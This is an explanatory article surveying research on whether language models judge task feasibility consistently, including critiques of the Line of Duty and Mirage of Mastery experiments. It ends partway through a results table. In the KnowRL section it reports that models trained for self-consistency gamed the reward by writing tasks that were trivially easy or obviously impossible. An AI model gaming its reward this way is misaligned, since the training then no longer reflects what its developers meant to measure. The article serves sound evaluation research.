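# Consistency of language model judgements about whether tasks are feasible

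## What a feasibility verdict is and when it should stay the same

A feasibility verdict is a language model's judgement about whether a task is possible. The model may state it in words ("I can do this", "this has no solution") or show it by attempting or declining the task. People use these verdicts to decide which tasks to give a model. Agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, rely on their own verdicts, so an agent that wrongly judges a task feasible keeps spending time and money on it. Since 2025, several experiments have tested how consistent these verdicts are, mostly by changing a task slightly and asking again.

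Suppose a household gives an agent three tools, one that looks up bills, one that reads the bank balance and one that sends payments, and asks it to "pay the March electricity bill of £84 from the joint account". The account holds £90. A reliable model judges this feasible. It gives the same verdict to "please settle what we owe for electricity in March, £84, out of the joint account", because only the wording is different. If the payment tool is removed and the original request stays the same, the right verdict becomes "infeasible", because the agent can still find the bill and read the balance, but no sequence of steps with those two tools moves any money. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a similar missing payment tool, in which an agent that stops early spends less than a tenth of what it would spend by carrying on until it fails.

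The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the verdict should change. The removal should reverse the verdict even though it left the request's wording intact, and the rewording should have no effect despite changing nearly every word.

### What the question can mean

"Is this feasible?" can mean whether the problem is well posed, whether the environment and tools permit a solution, or whether this particular model would succeed. These questions can have different answers, as variations on the household's request show (the success rates are invented).

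| Request | Well posed? | Do the tools and data permit it? | Would this model succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the £84 bill | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Pay the £84 bill, with the payment tool removed | Yes | No | Never |
| Pay the £84 bill in full with a single payment of £60 | No | No | Never |
| Check ten years of bills against bank statements and pay whatever is still owed | Yes | Yes | 3 times in 10 |

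Task feasibility means that the task is well-posed and the environment permits it, so some correct completion exists, whoever attempts it. Model capability is a property of one model and is most naturally stated as a success rate over repeated attempts. A model that declines the ten-year check is wrong about whether the task is feasible but nearly right about its own ability to do it.

Researchers use "feasible" in different senses. The title question of Gupta, Varshney and colleagues (2023), *John is 50 years old, can his son be 65?*, can be answered from the stated facts and some common knowledge, without tools or special skill. (GPT-3 answered 62% of their yes/no questions correctly, where chance would give 50%.) Cheng and colleagues count a task as infeasible when the environment lacks the tools it requires. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) instruct the model to mark a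 task infeasible if it is beyond the model's own reasoning capabilities, so they are studying self-knowledge, a model's ability to say correctly what it can and cannot do. Instability figures from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

A model can fail at many tasks that are feasible. When Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the unaltered tasks of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs that they count as feasible, it completed 19.4% of them. Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, however, and some tasks may not be feasible as written. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier audit that found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

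### Changes that should and should not matter

A perturbation is a small deliberate change to a task or to the question about it. It is feasibility-preserving if it leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and feasibility-changing if it makes a feasible task infeasible or the reverse. A flip is a change of verdict between two versions. It is an error after a feasibility-preserving perturbation and the desired result after a feasibility-changing one. The underlying principle, that equivalent representations of a problem should lead to the same decision, is an old one in the study of rational choice. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) restate it for AI agents in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*.

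Paraphrasing is the most common way to perturb a task without changing its feasibility. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a strict version that keeps the meaning and every quantity. Kale and Nadadur make larger changes. They swap technical terms for equivalents from the same field, translate the instructions into German, Spanish or French, shift the numbers by about 15%, and reorder lists whose order doesn't matter. Other experimenters insert irrelevant sentences. A tester can change feasibility by deleting a premise that a mathematics problem needs, adding a condition that contradicts the rest, or removing a tool that the agent can't replace.

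The tester has to establish case by case whether an edit changes a task's feasibility. A seemingly harmless change to the numbers can make a task impossible. If the £84 bill rises by 15%, it comes to £96.60, more than the £90 in the account, so the household can no longer pay it and a model is right to change its verdict. Removing a tool to make a task impossible can fail if the agent can still complete the task with its remaining tools.

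The classification also depends on the question. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender of patients in short medical case descriptions. The swap should not have changed the answers to their treatment questions, but it should have reversed the answer when they asked "Is this patient male?" That answer reversed in 87% of cases for a small Llama model and 96% for a larger one.

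That last check is a positive control, and a fair test of feasibility verdicts needs one too. A model that answers "feasible" to everything is useless, but it looks perfectly stable under paraphrase, translation and reordering because its verdict never changes. Only a perturbation that changes whether the task is feasible exposes it. A model that answers at random changes its verdict on half of the pairs where it should and half of the pairs where it should not. The difference between these two rates distinguishes a good model, so an experiment needs to report both.

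Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average success rate of their nine models on the original tasks (59.6%), but it carried on with 54.6% of the tasks they had made impossible. GPT-5.5 completed fewer of the original tasks (51.1%) but carried on with only 23.5% of the impossible ones. A test on feasible tasks alone would have ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro above GPT-5.5, the reverse of their order on the impossible tasks.

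### Verdicts that change when the prompt does not

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield "feasible" on one run and "infeasible" on the next. Testers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still vary at this setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the main reason. A server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

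Even a little randomness in a model's answers can change many verdicts between runs. If a model answers "feasible" to a certain prompt with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. If an experimenter asks about each task once in its original wording and once in a paraphrase, and finds that 18% of verdicts changed, this randomness alone might explain the result.

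A flip rate needs a baseline, which can be measured by asking about the unchanged task several times and counting how often the model's verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this for verdicts on who was at fault in everyday quarrels. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the unedited stories. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or dropping a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range and so doesn't by itself show fragility. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, well above the range. The study concerns moral verdicts, but the same comparison applies to any categorical answer.

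Repeating the prompt can show that an edit has an effect, but not that the effect occurs for the reason the experimenter has in mind. When Yang and colleagues swapped patients' gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, and when they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. In a second dataset, they compared edits of gender and style with repeated sampling, and found effects distinguishable from random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer distinguishable when compared with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. The share had to be similar because paraphrases that altered more of the text caused more flips. On one question, about whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the altered share went from 5% to 60%.

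A study of feasibility verdicts therefore needs both baselines to claim, for example, that swapping the technical terms makes models lose confidence. The repeated prompt is enough if the claim is only that verdicts are unstable under rewording.

### What disagreement proves about error

Suppose two versions of a task share one correct verdict. If the model calls one feasible and the other infeasible, exactly one of those verdicts is wrong, and we know this without knowing which. Over many such pairs, let d be the share on which the verdicts disagree and b the share on which both are wrong. Each disagreeing pair contributes one error and each doubly wrong pair contributes two, so the average error rate across both versions is

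(d + 2b) / 2 = d/2 + b.

Since b cannot be negative, the error rate is at least d/2. If a model disagrees with itself on 30 of 100 pairs, at least 30 of its 200 verdicts are wrong, or 15%. The cause of the disagreement is irrelevant here: a verdict that went wrong through sampling noise is still wrong. Nor does the tester need an answer key, only the assurance that the two versions share an answer. Any score that counts opposite verdicts on equivalent tasks can serve as d, including Kale and Nadadur's SKEW score, the share of pairs within a set of near-identical tasks that receive opposite verdicts. (Their MIRAGE score instead counts the perturbed tasks that a model judges infeasible after judging the originals feasible.)

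The bound is only a lower bound on the error rate. If the model is also wrong on both members of 20 of the 70 pairs where it agrees with itself, its error rate is 35%, but d does not measure the extra 20 points. Even at d = 0, the model may be right or wrong about everything.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much error stays hidden in this way. They work with probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. The average error of two probability reports equals half the gap between them plus the distance from the truth to the interval between them. In one case the true probability was 0.694, and a model reported 0.84 through one form of question and 0.97 through another. Half the gap is 0.065 and the average error is 0.211, so disagreement accounted for less than a third of the error. Across 1,000 small artificial problems with exactly computable answers, disagreement accounted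 for between 11% and 52% of the average error, depending on the model and the method of reading out its probabilities.

Models can also be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put finance exam questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in many altered versions. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the versions, and in most of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. By their counts, about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, against 34% of the others, but highly consistent answers were so much more numerous that they included most of the errors. One of the ten perturbation types was negation, which inverts the question and so changes the right answer. Like a model that always answers "feasible", a model that ignores the inversion and repeats its answer scores as perfectly consistent.

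The d/2 bound has an exception because "feasible" can mean either that the task can be done or that the model can do it. A paraphrase doesn't change whether the task can be done, but it may change whether the model can do it. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and compared their success rates with those on the original wording. Some models' success rates fell noticeably more than others'. If a model succeeds with one phrasing and fails with another, its verdicts of "feasible" for the first and "infeasible" for the second may both be correct as statements about its own ability.

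Whether such a flip counts as an error depends on what capability means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should decide this before they measure anything. In their simplest model, a score on a question is the sum of a true score, a systematic shift due to the phrasing, and random noise. If capability means the true score, averaged over all the natural ways of putting the question, then it doesn't depend on the phrasing, and neither should the verdict. If it means the chance of success on the particular prompt, then it includes the shift, and a flip may reflect accurate self-knowledge. To find out which flips are mistakes, an experimenter has to let the model attempt both versions several times each, because comparing the verdicts is not enough.

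### Verdicts given as probabilities

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how much a model's answer has shifted. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model's probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the verdict stays the same. A much smaller fall, from 0.51 to 0.49, counts as a flip. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask the model for a probability of success and judge the probabilities by two separate standards.

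Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, a well-calibrated model should complete about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

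Suppose a model gives four tasks probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and succeeds at the ones it rated 0.9 and 0.6. Its average estimate is 0.65 and its success rate is 0.5, so its estimates are 15 points too high on average. With more tasks, one would make this comparison separately for high, middling and low estimates. AUROC compares each success with each failure. The success has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 0.15 from every estimate would correct the average but leave the AUROC unchanged. A model that answered 0.5 for all four tasks would also have the right average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would not help in choosing which task to give it. AUROC works equally well for scores the model never states, such as the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a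 model's internal activations.

Calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures can also change separately as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after finishing a task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

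## Models judging tasks they wrote themselves

The simplest consistency test leaves the task exactly as it is and has the same model judge it twice, in different roles. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, had models write tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible, then gave each model its own tasks to attempt or decline. (The same researchers' MIRAGE experiment adds a step in between that alters the tasks.)

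They adapted the method from research on whether models agree with their own answers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li's team call agreement between a model's answer and its judgement of that answer generator-validator consistency. A model that approves everything could otherwise score perfectly, so on some tasks the team asked at random for a right or a wrong answer, and on others they made the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4, since superseded, was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 95% on factual questions but only 52% on a task about keeping to an assigned persona's beliefs.

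### The design of *Line of Duty*

Kale and Nadadur tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large 24.11. Each model wrote 450 feasible and 450 infeasible tasks, all meant to be close to the limit of its abilities. The researchers removed malformed tasks and drew 400 of each kind at random. The model then either attempted each of its tasks, which counted as a verdict of "feasible", or declined it and picked one of eleven reasons from a list. The temperature was 1 for writing, to get varied tasks, and 0 for judging. The researchers used two styles of prompt, a plain one and an elaborate one that included a challenge to the model and an instruction to analyse the question first.

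The eleven reasons belong to five types of self-knowledge. The examples are infeasible tasks that Claude wrote.

| Type | Reasons for infeasibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ceiling | Too little expertise; too much computation; illogical or ill-formed | Work out how many dreams it takes to build a house from tomorrow's memories |
| Contextual awareness | Missing context; incoherent context | Fix a function, given only the word "ERROR" |
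| Identification of ambiguity | Vague or open-ended; no scientific consensus | Give the definitive explanation of how consciousness evolved |
| Ethical integrity | Malicious intent; offensive topic | Write a guide to entering private networks without permission |
| Temporal perception | Abstract time setting; outside the training data | Analyse the effects of the 2024 Paris Olympics |

"Infeasible" has several meanings here. Nobody can do the "ERROR" task. The Olympics task was infeasible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only because its training data ended too early, and a current model could do it. A model that declines to write the network guide could write it but is unwilling to.

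### Four scores

Suppose a model writes ten tasks as feasible and ten as infeasible, and later treats them as follows. The model gave no reason for infeasibility when it wrote the feasible tasks, so any reason it later gives for declining one of them counts as a different reason.

| Written as | Attempted | Declined, same reason | Declined, different reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 8 | – | 2 |
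| Infeasible | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of all tasks on which the model's two judgements match, including the reason: (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70. Foresight is the share of the tasks written as infeasible that the model later declines for the same reason: 6/10 = 0.60. Insight is the share of all the tasks the model declines that it had written as infeasible for the same reason: 6 / (2 + 6 + 3) = 0.55.

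Confidence balance compares how often the model changes its verdict in each direction. The model declined 2 of the 10 tasks it had written as feasible, a rate of 0.2, which Kale and Nadadur call overconfidence. It attempted 1 of the 10 it had written as infeasible, a rate of 0.1, which they call conservatism. Confidence balance is the first rate minus the second, divided by the larger of the two, (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.5. It runs from −1, where every change of verdict is conservative, to 1, where every change is overconfident.

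### Results by model

Foresight and insight are averages over both prompt styles.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, elaborate prompt | Foresight | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

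GPT-4o with the elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with the plain one had the highest accuracy, 0.80. A model that attempted every task would score 0.50.

The paper's tables show disagreement in at least 20% of cases. The abstract describes this result badly, stating that GPT-4o and Mistral Large "are not sure of their own capabilities more than ...", which most readers will take to mean that the models are unsure in over 80% of cases. The 20% figure doesn't apply to everyday use, because Kale and Nadadur asked for tasks near the limit, where disagreement is most likely. They nevertheless present it as the rate at which models misjudge themselves when answering users.

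They also conclude from the higher foresight scores that models are better at writing tasks that test their limits than at classifying tasks. The formulas don't support this, because foresight and insight differ only in their denominators, and foresight is higher whenever the model declines more "feasible" tasks than it attempts "infeasible" ones. The gap therefore shows which way the verdicts changed, but not whether the model erred in writing the tasks or in classifying them.

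### Same verdict, different reason

Accuracy is too strict a measure of whether a model's verdicts are consistent. If a model writes a task to be infeasible because the context is incoherent and later declines it as illogical, it has judged the task infeasible both times, but accuracy counts this as a disagreement. In the worked example, the model's verdicts match on 17 of 20 tasks (85%), but its accuracy is 70%.

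The published scores and the 400/400 split give approximate counts. With the elaborate prompt, GPT-4o declined about 84 of the 400 tasks it had written as feasible. Of the 400 it had written as infeasible, it declined about 324 for the original reason and 68 for another, and attempted about 8. Its verdicts therefore matched its original labels on about 89% of tasks. Across the five models and two prompts, the match ranges from about 79% to 91%, give or take two points for rounding. With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o both match on about 91% of tasks, although Kale and Nadadur write that Gemini 1.5 Flash struggles most to discern its own limits.

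The same calculation changes the ranking of the five types. The ranking is based on averages over the five models, assuming 80 tasks of each kind per type.

| Type | Accuracy | Matching verdicts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of ambiguity | 85% | 91% |
| Ethical integrity | 79% | 83% |
| Temporal perception | 73% | 88% |
| Functional ceiling | 70% | 76% |
| Contextual awareness | 66% | 88% |

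Kale and Nadadur report that models were weakest in contextual awareness and temporal perception. Every model had its lowest combined foresight and insight score in one of the two. Mistral Large's accuracy on contextual tasks was 0.57, the lowest for any model and task type. But its verdicts were fairly stable, matching on about 90% of these tasks, and it lost accuracy mostly on tasks that it declined for a different reason. This fits the paper's analysis of mismatched reasons, in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large most often confused contextual reasons with functional ones, typically by calling an incoherent context illogical. That confusion matters if the model is supposed to ask the user for the missing information.

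Verdicts were least stable for functional ceiling tasks, the type most directly concerned with what the model can do. Gemini's verdicts matched on only about two thirds of them.

### Whether the model could do the task

GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral Large all have the maximum confidence balance of 1 on functional tasks, because they almost never attempted a functional task they had written as infeasible. The accuracy and foresight scores imply that GPT-4o declined about 18% of the functional tasks it had written as feasible, Mistral Large about 46% and Claude about 57%. A model that changed its verdict on a single task out of 160 could also score 1.

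The word "overconfidence" is also misleading, because nobody checked whether the models could do the tasks. One task that Claude wrote as feasible asks for a story of exactly 200 words in which every third word is an adjective, every seventh is a compound and no word occurs twice. A grader could easily check such a story. If Claude later declined the task, the study would count this as overconfidence. But if Claude could write the story, its first verdict was right and the later one was a false abstention (declining a feasible task). If Claude attempted the story and broke half the rules, the study would count its verdicts as consistent. Kale and Nadadur themselves attribute a positive balance on functional tasks to too much confidence when writing them, but on ethical tasks to too much caution when answering.

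Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, compared what models expected with what they then did. They asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. A model can do this by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. Nearly all the models instead wrote factual questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might pick Berlin.

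In another test by Ezra and colleagues, models predicted whether they would answer about 1,000 requests, some of them about crime or danger, and then received the requests. Nearly all models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. On ethical tasks in *Line of Duty*, most changes went the other way, from "feasible" to a refusal. The second prompt may explain part of the difference, since Kale and Nadadur gave the model a list of reasons to decline, while Ezra and colleagues simply made the request.

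The France question also shows why the first step of *Line of Duty* is a doubtful measure of what a model believes. A model told to write an infeasible task may write a feasible one by mistake and then correctly attempt it. Newer models still struggle to write tasks of a set difficulty. In *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model put four rounds of questions to two other models and then had to write a mathematics problem that exactly one of them would solve. The best writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, and weaker writers mostly wrote problems that were too easy. These problems were aimed at other models' limits, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model can write tasks beyond its own.

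A model may also strongly prefer one answer when generating, even though it would accept several when checking. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models to agree with themselves, starts from this problem and corrects for it by subtracting a measure of how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked for a wrong one. *RankAlign* (2025) correlates the model's generating and checking scores over a range of candidate answers instead of relying on a single sampled answer. A comparable feasibility study would have each model judge many tasks, including ones it was unlikely to write.

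If the writing step counts as a verdict, a model's error rate is at least half its disagreement rate. The two verdicts differed on 9% to 21% of tasks, so at least 4% to 11% of a model's verdicts were wrong.

### Reruns and training

Newer models have superseded all five that Kale and Nadadur tested, so the results do not show how current models would perform. The ACL Anthology's list of Kale's papers, *Sahil Kale*, includes no rerun of the tests on later frontier models.

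The closest thing to a replication is *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), which repeated the procedure on two small models, using the plain prompts and 250 tasks of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B was consistent on 33.6% of tasks and Qwen 2.5 7B on 39.2%. If the scoring was as strict as in the original study, both models would have scored higher by attempting every task.

Kale and Dhami then trained the models to be more consistent. Each model wrote tasks and judged every one eight times, and its reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, agreement rose to 43.0% for Llama and 48.3% for Qwen. The "28%" gain in the abstract is relative, and Llama gained about nine percentage points. The reward didn't depend on whether the judgements were right, and the models raised their reward by writing tasks that were far too easy or far too hard, or that mentioned things a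 text model obviously can't do, such as generating images. The researchers had to filter out these tasks. There is some evidence that the training did more than make the models repeat themselves, because their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also rose by six to seven points on questions that people had labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

Kale and Dhami list a temperature of 0 for the eight judgements, which raises a further doubt. At that setting the judgements should be nearly identical, so the reward would barely distinguish one task from another.

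Li and colleagues had more success with ordinary questions. They trained a model only on the pairs in which its answer was consistent with its own check of that answer, which raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B from 60% to 93%. The training used no labelled data, and it also improved the quality of the model's answers and its accuracy as a checker.

### When agreement is harmful

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) suggests that a model's agreement with itself can be a bad sign. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was asked to produce something with a stated property and then to judge whether its own output had that property. For instance, it wrote an example of a concept and was later asked if the example was valid. The twelve tests covered 491 concepts and 3,951 cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this agreement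 generator-evaluator self-consistency, and rescale it so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Models agreed with themselves well on valid examples (0.89 on average) and less well on examples they had deliberately made invalid (0.67). Agreement was no better than chance (−0.08) when they had to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later recognise the reasoning as incomplete. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper that Mancoridis co-wrote, also found that models rejected their own examples, with inconsistency between 0.02 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.

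Unlike *Line of Duty*, the 2026 study by Mancoridis and Hitzig measures how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. They ran 200 cases five more times each, and on average 92% of a case's runs gave its majority result. Random variation therefore explains some of the disagreement, but it does not explain chance-level agreement on a test.

They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a catalogue that physicians had confirmed. They compared this rate with the model's consistency for each medical concept, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. They estimate that, at equal exam accuracy, a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

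A consistent model may apply the same wrong rule when it writes an answer and when it reviews one. Suppose a model's rule is that a certain symptom can wait until morning, when in fact it can't. The model gives that advice, then approves it when asked to review it for safety. A less consistent model might have flagged the advice. When an agent checks its own work, high agreement of this kind removes the warning that the review is supposed to provide.

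The evidence for this is limited. The association holds between models, but there were only ten, and it is only moderately strong when errors are clustered by both model and concept (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The association also weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test about incomplete reasoning, one of twelve. They could not fully separate consistency from a habit of saying yes, which would raise a model's score on many of the tests even if it had no stable grasp of the concept.

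The finding still matters for feasibility verdicts, because an agent that wrongly judges that it can do a task may well repeat that judgement when asked again. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing which tasks each model can actually do, and *Line of Duty* did not collect that information.

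## Altering tasks that a model has already called feasible

*Line of Duty* compared two verdicts on the same tasks. In a follow-up, *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur had each model write tasks it considered feasible, altered them in ways meant to keep them feasible, and asked the model to judge the altered versions. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 24.11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since superseded. Each model judged between 46% and 79% of its altered tasks infeasible.

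This experiment is the most direct test of whether a feasibility verdict survives small changes to a task, but it lacks an important control, and some of the published scores are incompatible with each other. Kale and Nadadur wanted to know whether models call a task feasible because they have memorised similar ones, which is a separate question from how often the verdicts change.

### How a model writes and approves a task

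In the first prompt, Kale and Nadadur tell the model that it is highly capable and understands its own limits. They ask for a task that it finds difficult but feasible, "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". The task has to come from one of four domains (science, technology, engineering or medicine) and use formal terminology. It has four parts:

- instructions
- data, including real-world entities and numbers
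- a mathematical formulation, meaning the relevant equations, probabilities or logical constraints
- an "ontology", which lists the key terms and the relations between them.

This invented example, much easier than the intended tasks, shows how the parts fit together. The instructions are to find the share of a randomly mating population that carries two copies of the same variant of a gene. The data are the frequencies of the three variants, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the formulation, the frequencies add up to 1 and the answer is the sum of their squares. The ontology lists "gene", "variant" and "population". The answer is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

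The model then receives its task in a separate validation prompt and must reply with only FEASIBLE or INFEASIBLE. Only tasks it calls feasible go on to the next stage. Kale and Nadadur added this step because models often disagree with themselves about tasks they have written.

However, the validation prompt calls the task "a simple task", although the first prompt asked for a difficult one. A model may approve a task partly because the prompt describes it as simple.

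A single approval is also weak evidence that a model would consistently call a task feasible. Kale and Nadadur list a temperature of 1 for the generation phase, in which they include validation, so the model probably sampled its answer at random. They use the first prompt to request borderline tasks, and a model that would call such a task feasible on only 70% of runs will probably approve it in a single check.

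### Three alterations, one after another

Each approved task goes through three modules in a fixed order.

The first alteration replaces the terminology. Kale and Nadadur have Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, swap the terms in the ontology for synonyms or other related terms from the same domain, and use the new terms in the instructions. Gemini also adapts the data and the mathematical formulation to the new terms, and adds any data that the new version needs. According to the paper, this step also changes the relations between terms, but the prompt is less clear, since it first includes an instruction to maintain the other relations and later refers to new ones.

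The second module uses Google Translate to translate the instructions, but not the data, into German, Spanish or French. Kale and Nadadur chose these languages because the models had named them as the ones they had the most training material for and were most confident in.

The third module is a simple program that changes every number in the data by about 15% and shuffles any list whose order doesn't matter. It changes the numbers because models can memorise particular values along with a problem.

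Every altered task has therefore gone through all three modules. If a model rejects one, the cause could be an unfamiliar term, the mixture of German instructions and English data, the new numbers, or a combination. The published scores don't separate these causes, and they aren't broken down by language. Altering some tasks with one module each would have shown which kind of change matters most.

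Two of the modules can also make a feasible task infeasible. Unlike a synonym, a related term may change the problem. For example, if Gemini replaces a drug with one that the body clears differently, the original equation may no longer apply, and Gemini has to detect this and correct the formulation. It may not always succeed, because the tasks are supposed to be near the limit of what much stronger models can do.

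The number module is riskier because it changes the data after Gemini has finished with the formulation. In the gene example, raising all three frequencies by 15% gives 0.69, 0.345 and 0.115, which add up to 1.15. The formulation still requires them to add up to 1, so the task is now contradictory and a careful model should reject it. Whole numbers cause similar trouble, since a trial with 7 patients becomes one with 8.05 unless the program rounds. The first prompt includes a request for probabilities and constraints, so the models may have written many tasks that are vulnerable to these problems.

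### The final verdict and the missing control

For the final verdict, Kale and Nadadur give the model the altered instructions, data and formulation, and ask whether the task is feasible "for you to answer in your current state". The model must write either FEASIBLE followed by a brief solution, or INFEASIBLE followed by a short explanation. The temperature is now 0.

The model has to give its verdict before it writes any of the solution. This verdict is a prediction of whether it could solve the task, and may differ from the one it would reach after trying.

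The prompt changes at this stage along with the task. The final prompt no longer calls the task simple, and it now reminds the model that it has limits and asks for a solution. Any of these changes could make a model more cautious. Giving the model its unaltered tasks with the same final prompt would show how much of the change in verdicts comes from the alterations. This would have taken little extra computation, since each model had 136 original tasks and 408 altered ones, but Kale and Nadadur report no such comparison.

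Kale and Nadadur's earlier results suggest that the control could matter a great deal. The accuracy and foresight figures in *Line of Duty* imply that models declined between 6% and 35% of the tasks they had written as feasible, even though the tasks were unaltered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rates, 30% and 35%. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rejected 46% of the altered tasks in *Mirage of Mastery*. The rates from the two papers shouldn't be subtracted, because the prompts differed and the earlier tasks had not passed a validation step. Still, a large part of the 46% could be instability unrelated to the alterations. Instability seems a much weaker explanation for GPT-4o, which declined only 13% to 21% of its unaltered tasks but 79% of the altered ones.

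Comparing the model's solutions for the original and altered tasks would have shown whether it could do either, and its explanations might have shown whether it objected to a contradiction in the data or doubted its own ability. Kale and Nadadur write that performance and self-assessment "degrade in tandem" when they alter the tasks, but they publish no figures on performance.

### The MIRAGE and SKEW scores

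Each model wrote 34 original tasks per domain. Each task has three altered versions, which makes 102 altered tasks per domain and 408 per model.

The two scores summarise the verdicts in different ways. Let m be the number of originals and n the number of altered versions of each, here 3. If the model judges kᵢ of the altered versions of task i infeasible, then

MIRAGE = (1/m) Σᵢ kᵢ / n.

Because every original has the same number of altered versions, this is the share of all altered tasks that the model judges infeasible. The formula leaves out the model's verdict on the original, so MIRAGE measures changes of verdict only if the model would still call every original feasible.

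SKEW includes the original, so each set contains t = n + 1 = 4 tasks, which form t(t − 1)/2 = 6 pairs. If uᵢ of the four verdicts are "infeasible", then uᵢ(t − uᵢ) pairs have opposite verdicts, and

SKEW = (1/m) Σᵢ uᵢ(t − uᵢ) / 6.

Kale and Nadadur write the formula as a sum over pairs, which comes to the same thing. When the original counts as feasible, uᵢ equals kᵢ, and a single original with its three altered versions can have these values:

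| Altered versions judged infeasible | MIRAGE | Pairs with opposite verdicts | SKEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

SKEW is highest when the four verdicts split evenly and falls again when the model rejects all three altered versions, because those three verdicts agree. The maximum is 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than it may look. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a model gets it by always rejecting exactly one altered version or by always rejecting all three, and a model that tosses a coin for each altered version averages 0.5. The first two models have different MIRAGE scores, 0.33 and 1.

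### Results by model and domain

These are the MIRAGE scores that Kale and Nadadur report, with an average added in the last column.

| Domain | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
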